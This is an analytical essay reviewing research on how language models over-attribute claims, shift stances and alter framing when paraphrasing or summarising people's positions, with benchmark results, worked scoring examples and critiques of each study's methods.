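Some inferences are worse than others for the person credited with them. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) tested how models interpret questions that people use to hint at something. Each item contains a question, a short description of the speaker and the situation, and five possible meanings. The same question appears in different situations. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father asks his daughter during a video game, and a confession when a panicked student asks her classmates.

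The researchers started from 300 everyday questions and had GPT-4o invent situations in which a speaker might use them to request, complain, offer, insult and so on. They showed the items to 62 people and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five readers chose the same meaning. For the main test, they picked 400 difficult ones. People averaged 88% on these. OpenAI's o3 did best among the twelve models, at 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. GPT-5 got 62% and the small GPT-5-nano got 45%.

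Arai and Ren describe two recurring errors relevant to paraphrase, the first of which they call malintent attribution. In one example, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Human readers took this to mean "I will help you, don't worry." The model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." It seems to have taken "confidently" as a sign of condescension, whereas people gave more weight to one sibling helping another. Human readers were generally reluctant to infer hostility without an explicit cue, while models tended to rely on a single negative detail.

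The second error is to overstate how strongly the evidence supports an inference. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music now asks, looking sheepish, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People take this as a request to lower the volume, but the model took it as an apology for not having considered the child's love for music. The parent might feel sorry, so the model's reading is possible, but it requires assumptions that listeners don't ordinarily make.

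People were charitable here, but they still recognised insults when the situation made them plain. When GPT-4o had written a situation to make a question insulting, the human consensus matched the intended meaning in nearly 90% of cases.

The scores have several limitations. The paper gives examples of the two errors but does not say how often each occurred, so readers cannot calculate how much more hostile the models were than people. The researchers also chose the hard items partly because human readers disagreed with the label GPT-4o had generated, so models that interpret situations much as GPT-4o does would be expected to do badly on them. GPT-4o itself scored 82% on the full dataset. Finally, the speakers are mostly relatives, friends and colleagues in ordinary situations. People might be much less charitable towards an opponent's remark about immigration, in which case agreement with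 the average reader would be a poor standard for a summary.

Instructions helped the weaker models. Arai and Ren tested a charitable prompt that warned against attributing hostile intent without support, a cautious prompt that warned against overcommitting to merely possible readings, and a step-by-step prompt that took the model through the question, the evidence and the speaker's intent in order. Such prompts raised GPT-5-nano from 41% to 73% on the full dataset and GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81%, but did little or nothing for larger models. The charitable and cautious prompts gave similar gains and the step-by-step prompt gave the largest, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to charity itself. The small models may have just needed to be told to look at the evidence.

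Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, report similar gains. They gave models a short summary of Paul Grice's theory that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming the speaker is trying to cooperate. Accuracy on 520 questions about implied meanings, such as irony, metaphor and indirect requests, rose by up to 9.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o passed the human score. But a paraphraser needs to do more than find the implied meanings that test-writers intended. It also needs the separate skill of not reading in meanings that aren't there.

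### When the speaker takes it back

If Joan withdrew the suggestion that she would accept a later rise, a summary of her view should leave it out too. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) built a test of such cases, with 271 items drawn from newspaper articles, recorded telephone conversations and invented dialogues. In one telephone call, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays golf near home, but later adds, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time."

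The researchers asked each model whether the suggested meaning was true, before and after the cancelling remark. For the GPT models, they asked ten times in each condition and used the share of "true" answers as the model's confidence. A model counted as drawing the inference if it favoured "true" before the cancellation, and it passed the cancellation test if its confidence then fell by any amount. Ninety people rated how likely the same meanings were on a seven-point scale. The table gives results for the 50 items from real telephone conversations, which were the hardest.

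| | Drew the inference | Became less confident after the cancellation | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 92% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 42% | 84% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 44% | 36% | 34% |

GPT-5.4's 36% may exaggerate the problem. If the model answered "false" all ten times before the cancellation, its confidence was already zero and could not fall. GPT-5.4 failed to draw the inference on 28 of the 50 items, so this may explain many of its failures. Of the 22 inferences it did draw, it became less confident about 17 (77%), compared with 20 of 21 (95%) for Qwen and 36 of 39 (92%) for people. GPT-5.4 still does worst, but the gap is much smaller and depends on only a few items.

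The test is also lenient in counting a drop from ten "true" answers to nine as a success. A model that is still 90% confident in an inference the speaker has disowned might well include it in a summary.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also replaced the natural cancellations with explicit denials, such as "I don't mean to imply that I can't help you with this problem." On the telephone items, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 36% to 50% and Qwen's from 84% to 88%. On the invented dialogues, GPT-5.4's rate barely changed (82% and 83%). The models respond to explicit denials, but not every time. Of the two kinds of cancellation, explicit denials matter more to a person in a political dispute, who may say "I am not calling for a ban" because they expect to be misread.

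In another experiment, they removed the speaker's words and asked only whether the suggested meaning was true. Llama 3.3 70B still got every item right for sentences in which "some" suggests "not all", because it could answer from what such speakers usually mean. A model could go wrong in the same way with Joan. If its training texts often pair limits on immigration with dislike of immigrants, it may label the dislike "implied" in her sentence regardless of her wording. A checker could test for this by asking about the inference with and without the source. If the answer is the same, the source probably contributed little to it.

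These results partly conflict with the hostile readings in *DRInQ*, because here the models missed inferences that people drew. The tests differ in that one makes the model choose among five meanings, while the other lets it reject a meaning as false. Arai and Ren cite several earlier studies in which models were too literal. Models seem to err in both directions, so telling a summariser to infer less would prevent some over-attribution but cause some omissions.

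### Supplying the premises that nobody stated

In argument reconstruction, the model is supposed to add things the writer left out. It turns ordinary prose into a list of premises and a conclusion, including the premises the writer took for granted. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system for this and ran it on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns, a debate website and language models. The average reconstruction had about eight premises, and about 41% of them were unstated. A summariser that presented all eight as the writer's own statements would credit the writer with about three things they did not say.

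The system uses a model to look for fallacies in the argument and then draft a reconstruction. The model translates the draft into formal logic. A separate program checks whether the reconstruction is valid, meaning that its premises guarantee its conclusion, and deletes any premise that no proof uses. The model then translates the result back into English and judges whether it is faithful to the original. If the draft fails, the model tries again with feedback.

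Ryu and colleagues found that the single faithfulness test in an earlier version of the system was too lenient, so they replaced it with tests of accuracy, completeness and parsimony. Accuracy requires that the premises and conclusion match what the writer meant. Completeness requires every premise the argument needs, and parsimony excludes any it doesn't need. A typical accuracy failure is a premise that is more general than the original, as when "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "All medicines reduce cold symptoms".

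The researchers compared methods by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge which of two reconstructions was more faithful. The last column below shows how often each method beat the new system, excluding ties.

| Method | Logically valid reconstructions | Comparisons won against the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted directly without extended reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
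| GPT-5.2, prompted directly with maximum reasoning | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| New system | 100% | Not applicable |

The earlier system always produced a valid argument but was by far the least faithful. It treated every argument as an attempt at strict proof, so it made writers who were generalising from evidence appear to claim certainty. A paraphrase may seem logical because the paraphraser repaired the writer's reasoning. The new system avoids some of this by using the linking premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which commits the writer to little beyond the argument they made.

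On faithfulness, the new system beat GPT-5.2 about 51% of the time, which is close to a draw. The judge was the same model that the system runs on, and a model may favour its own style. Ryu and colleagues compared the judge's choices with human ones and found 89.5% accuracy. But the comparisons don't measure how many reconstructions were faithful, because the better of two reconstructions could still be poor.

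Joan's sentence implies that there are too few homes. To reach her conclusion, the argument needs another premise, and more than one would work. She would probably accept "While there are too few homes, immigration should not rise." The broader premise "No country should ever admit people it cannot house" would make the argument equally valid, but it would also commit her to turning away refugees in a war. A careful paraphrase would use the narrower premise and say that Joan seems to assume it.

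### Altered quotations and wrong sources

All the tests so far use short, artificial tasks. The best figures on attribution in everyday use come from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. They assessed 2,709 answers.

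The journalists found significant problems with direct quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that included any. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. According to Nieman Lab, an earlier BBC study found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. The 12% is a share of answers and the 13% is a share of quotations, so comparing them doesn't show whether the problem grew or shrank.

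The quotation errors vary in seriousness. The leader of a British trade union said that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as rejecting "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". This would be nearly acceptable as a paraphrase, and an entailment check would probably pass it, but it is false as a quotation because she never used those words. Another Perplexity answer changed the substance. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the European Union were "not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet". ChatGPT quoted a Ukrainian minister correctly but attributed the words to President Zelensky.

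Sourcing caused more problems than quotation, with significant problems in 31% of all answers. That figure includes answers with no links, so it isn't a rate of false attribution. The clearest cases of over-attribution involved the broadcasters themselves. When the Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a broadcaster or other source with claims that the journalists could not verify or found to be wrong. No other assistant did so in more than 4%. EBU suggests this may be partly because the questions began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini may have named the requested source without using it.

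The opposite error also occurred when Copilot presented as fact a Czech politician's opinion that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. About 6% of answers had significant problems of this kind, either presenting opinions as facts or crediting them to the wrong person.

Many of the questions were about simple facts rather than anyone's position, and the models behind these assistants are well over a year old. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The 2025 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often current assistants misquote people, but the kinds of error are still worth looking for.

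### Scoring one paraphrase

A check for over-attribution needs to record how well the source supports each clause of a summary and how the summary presents that clause. Support can have four levels. A clause is stated if it matches the speaker's words, allowing for synonyms. It is implied if the words and their ordinary use commit the speaker to it or clearly suggest it. It is inferred if the reader must add an assumption of their own, however reasonable, and unsupported if even that would not be enough.

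How much support a clause needs depends on how the summary presents it. Text in quotation marks must use Joan's exact words. "Joan says" or "Joan promises" needs a claim she stated, while "Joan thinks" can rest on one she implied. A comment in the summariser's own voice doesn't attribute anything to Joan.

Here is a paraphrase of Joan's sentence: "Joan says she would keep immigration at today's level until more homes are built, because she thinks there are too few. She says newcomers drive up rents, and she promises to admit more people once the homes are finished. She is uneasy about foreign neighbours. Her policy would probably keep some families apart for longer."

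| Clause | Support | Presented as | Over-attributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep immigration at today's level until more homes are built | Stated | Her statement | No |
| Thinks there are too few homes | Implied | Her view | No |
| Says newcomers drive up rents | Inferred (she may have had overcrowding in mind) | Her statement | Yes |
| Promises to admit more people afterwards | Implied | Her statement | Yes |
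| Is uneasy about foreign neighbours | Unsupported | Her view | Yes |
| Policy would probably keep some families apart | Inferred | The summariser's comment | Not attributed to her |

The over-attribution rate is then the number of over-attributed clauses divided by the number of clauses attributed to the speaker:

over-attribution rate = 3 / 5 = 60%

The rate is an illustration, not an established measure. An ordinary entailment check that accepts implications would also reject three of the six clauses, but not the same three. It would reject the comment about families, which the summary never attributed to Joan. It could accept the promise if the splitter changed "promises to" to "would".

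A summariser could lower the rate by padding the paraphrase with safe clauses, so the counts should appear beside it. The remark about foreign neighbours also counts the same as the one about rents, although Joan would surely mind it more. Annotators will disagree about whether some clauses are implied or only inferred. It would help if they judged the support for each clause with "says" and "thinks" removed, so that a confident verb didn't sway them, and if the rate were calculated under both readings when they disagreed. For example, if some of them thought the shortage of homes was only inferred, Joan's paraphrase would score 80% on their reading instead of 60%.

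## Does the author's stance survive the paraphrase?

A summary can misreport how strongly someone feels without attributing any new claims to them. For example, "Joan would keep immigration where it is now until there is more housing" and "Joan is dead set against any rise in immigration until there is more housing" give much the same policy and the same condition, but the second makes her sound fiercer. To catch this, an automatic checker has to identify the stance in both the original and the paraphrase and compare them.

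Stance detection is the task of labelling a text by its author's attitude towards a target, which can be a person, a policy or a full proposition. The label is usually "favour", "against" or "neither". *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) made the task a public competition, using 4,870 English tweets about six targets. The tweet "The pregnant are more than walking incubators, and have rights!" is labelled "favour" if the target is the legalisation of abortion and "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. The text need not mention the target. For example, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts as "against" Donald Trump.

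Tone is a poor measure of stance. Martin could argue for more immigration by praising foreign nurses or by complaining about closed hospital wards. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, found that knowing whether a tweet is positive or negative helps to classify its stance but isn't enough.

The competition's annotators could mark a tweet as neutral or as giving no clue to the author's stance. They chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of tweets, so the organisers merged the two options. A test of paraphrases has to keep them separate, because leaving out the author's view is different from calling the author undecided.

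The best of the 19 teams scored 67.8 out of 100, barely above the 65.2 a program would get by always guessing the more common side for each target. Models now do better, but they still make many errors. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested several models with reasoning switched off. On 3,006 English items with three labels, GPT-5.6 was right 78.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.8%. On 2,584 items from Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 made about 655 errors, but only 35 confused support with opposition, and the rest involved the neutral label. Both models also did worse when the target was a full claim, as it must be in tests of contested positions, than when it was a noun phrase. This may be because claims contain negations and conditions.

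### A writer, a reader and a matrix

In *Stance Drift*, Liu and colleagues used stance detection to test whether a position survives being written up by one model and read by another. Each trial has two steps:

1. The first call to a model receives a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of the five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". It writes an argument of up to 100 words for that stance without naming it.
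2. A second call to the same model sees only the proposition and the argument, and picks the stance that the argument takes.

The researchers ran 100 trials for each of five stances on each of 112 debating propositions, or 56,000 arguments per model. They recorded the results for each proposition in a five-by-five transition matrix T. The entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an argument written for stance i comes back as stance j. If every stance survived, the diagonal entries would all be 1 and the others 0.

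The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the mean of the diagonal, averaged over the propositions. For GPT-5.4, the five success rates give

SPR = (0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

Random guessing would score 0.2. The average hides a sharp split between strong and moderate stances:

| Stance given to the writer | Recovered by the reader | Where the rest went |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | 0.002 to "agree", 0.002 to disagreement |
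| Agree | 0.147 | 0.777 to "agree strongly", 0.076 to disagreement |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.297 to one side or the other |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.863 to "disagree strongly", 0.001 to agreement |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | 0.008 to "disagree", 0.011 to agreement |

GPT-5.4's paraphrases almost always kept the author's side of the issue, but they almost always turned moderate stances into strong ones. If the two strengths on each side counted as one label, the model's score would rise from 0.593 to about 0.92. A checker with only the labels "for", "against" and "neutral" would therefore miss most of the changes in stance.

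None of the nine models reached 0.7. In the next table, polarisation again means reading a moderate stance as extreme, and flipping means reading a stance as one on the opposite side. Each figure is a share of all trials. The small remainder consists of stances read as milder or neutral.

| Model | SPR | Polarisation | Flipping | Loss of neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
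| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.683 | 0.191 | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.673 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.216 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.158 | 0.180 | 0.137 |

All nine models polarised moderate stances more often than they moderated strong ones. If they simply found strength hard to judge, the two errors would be about equally common. All nine also polarised "disagree" more often than "agree". For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 82% for "disagree" and 14% for "agree". This matters for Joan, who disagrees that immigration should rise this year. A tester could partly check for the effect by also using the reverse proposition, "Immigration should not rise this year",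 which she agrees with.

After reading some of the arguments, Liu and colleagues suspected that models sometimes flip the stance because they mishandle negation, especially in propositions about bans. They also suspected that models may mistake cautious support for opposition when the argument acknowledges objections. If so, a writer who is fair to the other side is more likely to be misread.

Most attempts to reduce the drift did little. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.570 by default. Averaging five readings with the options shuffled gave 0.569, and adding three worked examples gave 0.573. Instructing the model to check its answers in both calls gave 0.586. Asking the reader to name the stance before choosing its letter gave 0.559 based on the five success rates, though the paper's text reports 0.589.

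GPT-5.4 improved more. Telling it to check its answers raised its score from 0.593 to 0.613, and asking it to check as an impartial reviewer raised it to 0.637. Adding medium reasoning to the reviewer prompt raised it to 0.775. The researchers didn't test reasoning without that prompt, so reasoning may account for most of the improvement. The whole gain came from separating moderate stances from strong ones. When those two strengths are merged, the best configuration scores about 0.91, slightly below the default, because it kept only 61% of neutral stances.

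### Did the writer or the reader get it wrong?

A low SPR doesn't show which step failed. Let W<sub>ik</sub> be the probability that an argument written for stance i really conveys stance k, and R<sub>kj</sub> the probability that the reader labels such an argument j. If the reader's errors depend only on the stance conveyed, then

T = WR

If the writer and the reader are each right 80% of the time, the pipeline recovers at least 64% of stances, and more if some errors cancel. A writer that always overstated and a reader that always understated could get a perfect score even if every human reader misjudged the original stance.

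To separate the two steps, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. They treated the majority label as what an argument conveyed.

| Stance given to the writer | Arguments that people read differently from the assigned stance | Arguments that GPT-5.4 read differently from people |
|---|---|---|
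| Agree strongly | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agree | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Neutral | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Disagree | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The writer failed to express "agree" clearly. One argument that was supposed to support abandoning AI begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully," and people naturally took it as disagreement. GPT-5.4, as the reader, labelled all 20 "disagree" arguments "disagree strongly", although people recognised the disagreement as moderate. These arguments said that AI brings large benefits and needs strict rules.

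This is good evidence that both steps can fail, but poor evidence of how often each does. The proposition was unusual, since across all 112 propositions only 7.6% of GPT-5.4's "agree" arguments came back as disagreement. Individual annotators matched the majority label 74% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time, but each annotator's own vote counted towards that majority. The study is small because labelling 100 arguments without help took each person about four hours, and the researchers feared that paid online workers would use AI.

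The experiment also differs from paraphrase because the writer starts from a label and has to invent the reasons, without guidance on how a moderate argument should differ from a strong one. A hundred words of reasons for one side may sound strong whoever writes them. Without a comparison to human writers, it's hard to know how much of the polarisation is specific to models.

### What a matching label can hide

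Five labels are still coarse, and a checker may detect an exaggeration or a lost condition only with the right proposition. If a summary dropped Joan's condition about housing, its label for "Immigration should rise this year" would still be correct. The proposition "Immigration could rise once more homes are built" would reveal the loss, because Joan's words suggest agreement and the summary would imply disagreement. For a conditional position, a checker needs at least one proposition that tests the condition.

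The SPR also treats all errors equally, so reporting Joan as strongly opposed to a rise counts the same as reporting her as strongly in favour. Liu and colleagues note that a tester could weight errors by their distance on the scale, though someone would have to choose the weights.

A paraphrase can get a perfect stance score and still omit or misstate the author's reasons. "Joan opposes raising immigration this year" keeps Joan's stance but leaves out housing, which is what she was talking about. "Joan opposes raising immigration this year because she is uneasy about foreign neighbours" also keeps her stance, but gives her a reason she didn't state. A stance check therefore has to run alongside checks for over-attribution and missing arguments.

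### An early attempt to preserve political leaning

*P³SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from *Stance Drift*, tested summaries of real news articles. The team used a classifier to label 500 articles, and summaries of them by six systems including the ChatGPT of the time, as left, centre or right by American standards. For every system, more than half the summaries got a different label from the original article, and about a quarter moved towards a partisan extreme.

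The same classifier also gave 57% and 61% of the reference summaries in two standard news collections a different label from the original article. The classifier may be unreliable on short texts, which seems at least as likely as the summary writers having changed the politics of most articles. Political leaning is also only a rough proxy for stance. For example, the classifier labelled a report on the arrest of a migrant boat's captain as "left", though it is hard to name a proposition that the report supports.

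The team's own system, P³SUM, tried to hold the label steady while writing. It used a diffusion language model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole summary over many steps (1,000 here), where most models write one word after another. At each step the classifier scored the draft, and the system adjusted the draft towards the article's label y:

adjusted draft = draft + λ × gradient of the classifier's score for y

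The gradient is the direction of change that raises the score fastest, and λ sets how hard the system pushes.

P³SUM kept the article's stance label in 54% to 55% of summaries on three datasets. Without the classifier's steering, the figure for the political articles was 34%. The best rival on those articles, Vicuna with an instruction to respect the article's bias, was only slightly behind P³SUM at 53.5%. Similar instructions helped some models and hurt others. The test also favoured P³SUM, because the same classifier steered and graded its summaries.

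People who checked 150 of P³SUM's summaries judged that 59% preserved the article's stance, close to the automatic figure. Liu, Feng and colleagues take this as support for the classifier, but the classifier and the human checkers could give similar averages while disagreeing about individual summaries. The checkers also found only 49% of the summaries faithful to the article's facts. In one example that the paper presents as a success, P³SUM's summary keeps the article's "centre" label but mentions only how different groups voted, although the article is about the difficulties facing Joe Biden as president-elect.

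### Which way do models drift?

Later work has mostly confirmed that models change stances, but the direction depends on the task. The best evidence that they make people sound more extreme comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second version from each person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted versions made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, even though the analysis left out versions that the writers had clearly rejected. In a follow-up, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did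 not significantly reduce the effect.

This study used human writers and readers, which *Stance Drift* mostly lacks. It also suggests that models distort a position less when they have the source text. Across 20 rating scales covering opinion, quality and emotion, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model saw only a rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. An experiment that starts from only a label therefore probably exaggerates the drift in an ordinary paraphrase.

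Models can also push both sides in the same direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve tweets from the 2016 competition while keeping their voice and meaning. They scored each tweet from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Gemma 3 12B moved tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against", and the other models behaved similarly on most topics. This analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, so a test that labelled tweets only as "for" or "against" would have recorded no change. The scores measure a classifier's confidence rather than strength of feeling, so clearer writing could also change them, but that alone should have moved the two sides apart.

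Other studies found a drift towards the middle. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no model. Participants with a model chose how much to use it, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. *Argument Collapse* (2026) reports that when nobody assigned a side, 63.4% of model essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of human ones. Models seem to overstate a position they are given but hedge when they are not given one.

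Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar of an essay which concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In a single edit, the model made the claim firmer by removing "perhaps" and made the opposition temporary by adding "until we can implement them efficiently". The label "against" fits both versions, so it doesn't capture these changes.

Newer results on news summaries also conflict on which way the stance shifts. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that about a third of articles favouring or opposing the Democrats had summaries that were more neutral towards the party. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised balanced sets of left, centre and right articles, and only 4% to 22% of the summaries came out as centrist. Both results could be right, since the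 first task condenses one author's article and the second merges several. A more neutral summary may suit a reader who wants the news, but it is an error for a reader who wants to know what the author thinks.

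## Do summaries make a position look better or worse than its author did?

The paraphrase in which Joan keeps a "barrier against newcomers" at its present height would pass the checks for over-attribution and stance, but it makes her look worse than her own words did, so a checker also has to measure framing.

### Measuring the slant of a summary

The simplest method is to label the tone or political leaning of the source, label the summary in the same way, and count how often the labels differ. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, write this as

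share of summaries with changed framing = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(source) ≠ f(summary)]

Here n is the number of summaries and f is the labeller, GPT-4o-mini, which labelled each text positive, neutral or negative. The bracketed term is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match.

This method is reliable only if the labeller judges a long article and a short summary by the same standard and seldom makes mistakes. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors on the two texts are unrelated, up to 36% of faithful summaries would seem to have changed the framing (1 − 0.8²). The errors probably coincide more often than this, because whatever causes an error on an article may also appear in its summary. Errors can also create a false trend towards neutrality. If the labeller calls a neutral article slanted but labels its summary correctly, the summary will seem to have removed a slant.

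Another method compares the summary with partisan texts on the same subject, either real coverage from the left and the right or summaries a model has written for each party. The summary counts as leaning toward the side whose texts it resembles more. This assumes that the two sets of partisan texts are equally far from neutral, and that they differ in slant and not just in which facts they mention.

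A researcher can also show a grader only the summary, ask whether it is left, centre or right, and compare the answer with a label someone else gave the source. This comparison works only if the grader and the labeller agree on where the centre is.

All three methods produce one result per text, so a single loaded word like "barrier" in an otherwise plain summary may not change it.

### What AI browsers do to the news

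Much of the best evidence on tools people actually use comes from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March 2026, the researchers opened 13,777 political articles in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and had each browser's built-in assistant summarise them, producing 41,331 summaries. The articles dated from January 2024 to June 2025 and came from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. GPT-5.2 labelled every article and summary for political leaning, stance towards each party, anger and fear, and a smaller classifier labelled negative tone.

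The summaries removed political bias and negative feeling much more often than they added them:

| Trait | Articles with the trait whose summary was more neutral | Articles without it whose summary gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right leaning | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Stance for or against a party | 33.0% | Under 5% |
| Negative tone | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

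Labelling errors could explain some of these changes. In a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on leaning 80% of the time, on anger 80% and on fear 74%. It is safer to compare the totals, since errors that affect articles and summaries equally cancel out:

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Some anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% | 59.5% |
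| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% | 20.2% |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% | 33.3% |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% | 40.6% |

All three browsers clearly reduced anger in their summaries, but how much they reduced political leaning varied much more. Edge halved the share of right-leaning texts. Comet hardly changed it, because it neutralised 19% of the right-leaning articles but gave about as many other articles a right-leaning summary.

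GPT-5.2 was also instructed to ignore the ideology of views that a text merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. A column that says "The border is out of control" would count as right-leaning, but a summary that says "The author argues that the border is out of control" could count as neutral, even though it conveys the author's view perfectly well. Some of the measured reduction in bias therefore probably comes just from attributing the opinions to the author, which a good paraphrase should do anyway.

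There are also several exceptions to the average. When summaries of neutral articles were slanted, they usually leaned the same way as the outlet. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and 1% got left-leaning ones. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6% got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. The outlet's name may have influenced the model, or the articles may have had a mild slant that GPT-5.2 detected only in the summaries. Researchers could test whether the name matters by putting the same article under a different outlet's name.

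On immigration, summaries moved to the left. Of the neutral articles, 10% got left-leaning summaries and 2% got right-leaning ones. Summaries also neutralised 36% of the right-leaning articles but only 16% of the left-leaning ones. The sample had only 528 articles on immigration, so the figure for each leaning is based on even fewer. On Israel and the Middle East, summaries instead neutralised more of the left-leaning articles (45%) than the right-leaning ones (33%). The researchers suggest that summaries shift towards whichever party people associate with a topic, but immigration doesn't fit this explanation, because Americans have traditionally associated it with the Republicans.

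Summaries also softened praise of Republicans (41.2% of such articles) more often than criticism of them (22.6%). After reading 20 articles with their summaries, the researchers concluded that praise often lies in emphasis and choice of quotations, which a summary easily loses, while criticism tends to be the substance of the article. This seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why Edge neutralised 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear" and "concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. For one article, Comet's summary used "argues" to present the claim that blaming Trump was misleading, while Edge's used "discusses" and presented the topic as whether Trump was responsible, which hides the fact that the author had reached a conclusion.

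Summaries were more likely to add fear than any other emotion. The researchers read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did, and found that the summaries had usually dropped hedges and context. One article spent 20 paragraphs on whether the government would send out promised "dividend checks", quoting both sides. Its summaries opened by saying that the payments were almost certainly not coming. Changing only the order can also make a summary more alarming, even if every statement in it is true. One article began by saying that firefighters had a fire under control and then described how it started, while its summaries began with the outbreak.

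On average, the source fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The researchers could not verify the rest against it. They checked 880 sentences by hand and found 163 inaccurate ones, of which 51 credited something to the wrong person or group. This often happened when the summary merged two speakers' statements, turning "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y".

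### Why other studies give different answers

Other studies are less reassuring, but much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Alessa and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models, all far behind current ones, on 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. The framing changed in 14.5% to 34.5% of the review summaries and in 21.9% to 26.2% of the interview summaries. The 34.5% figure was for Phi-3-mini, and most of those changes were favourable reviews that became neutral, which has little to do with contested positions.

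The tone label changed about as often in the interview summaries as in the browser summaries, where the combined rate for negative and non-negative articles was about 22%. The main difference is direction. About 17% of the browser summaries lost a negative tone and 4% to 5% gained one. In the interviews, which older models summarised, 9% to 13% of summaries went from negative to neutral and 7% to 9% went the other way. Newer models may be better at preserving tone, but an interview with several speakers is also harder to summarise than an article. Complete reversals between positive and negative affected fewer than 1% of the interviews.

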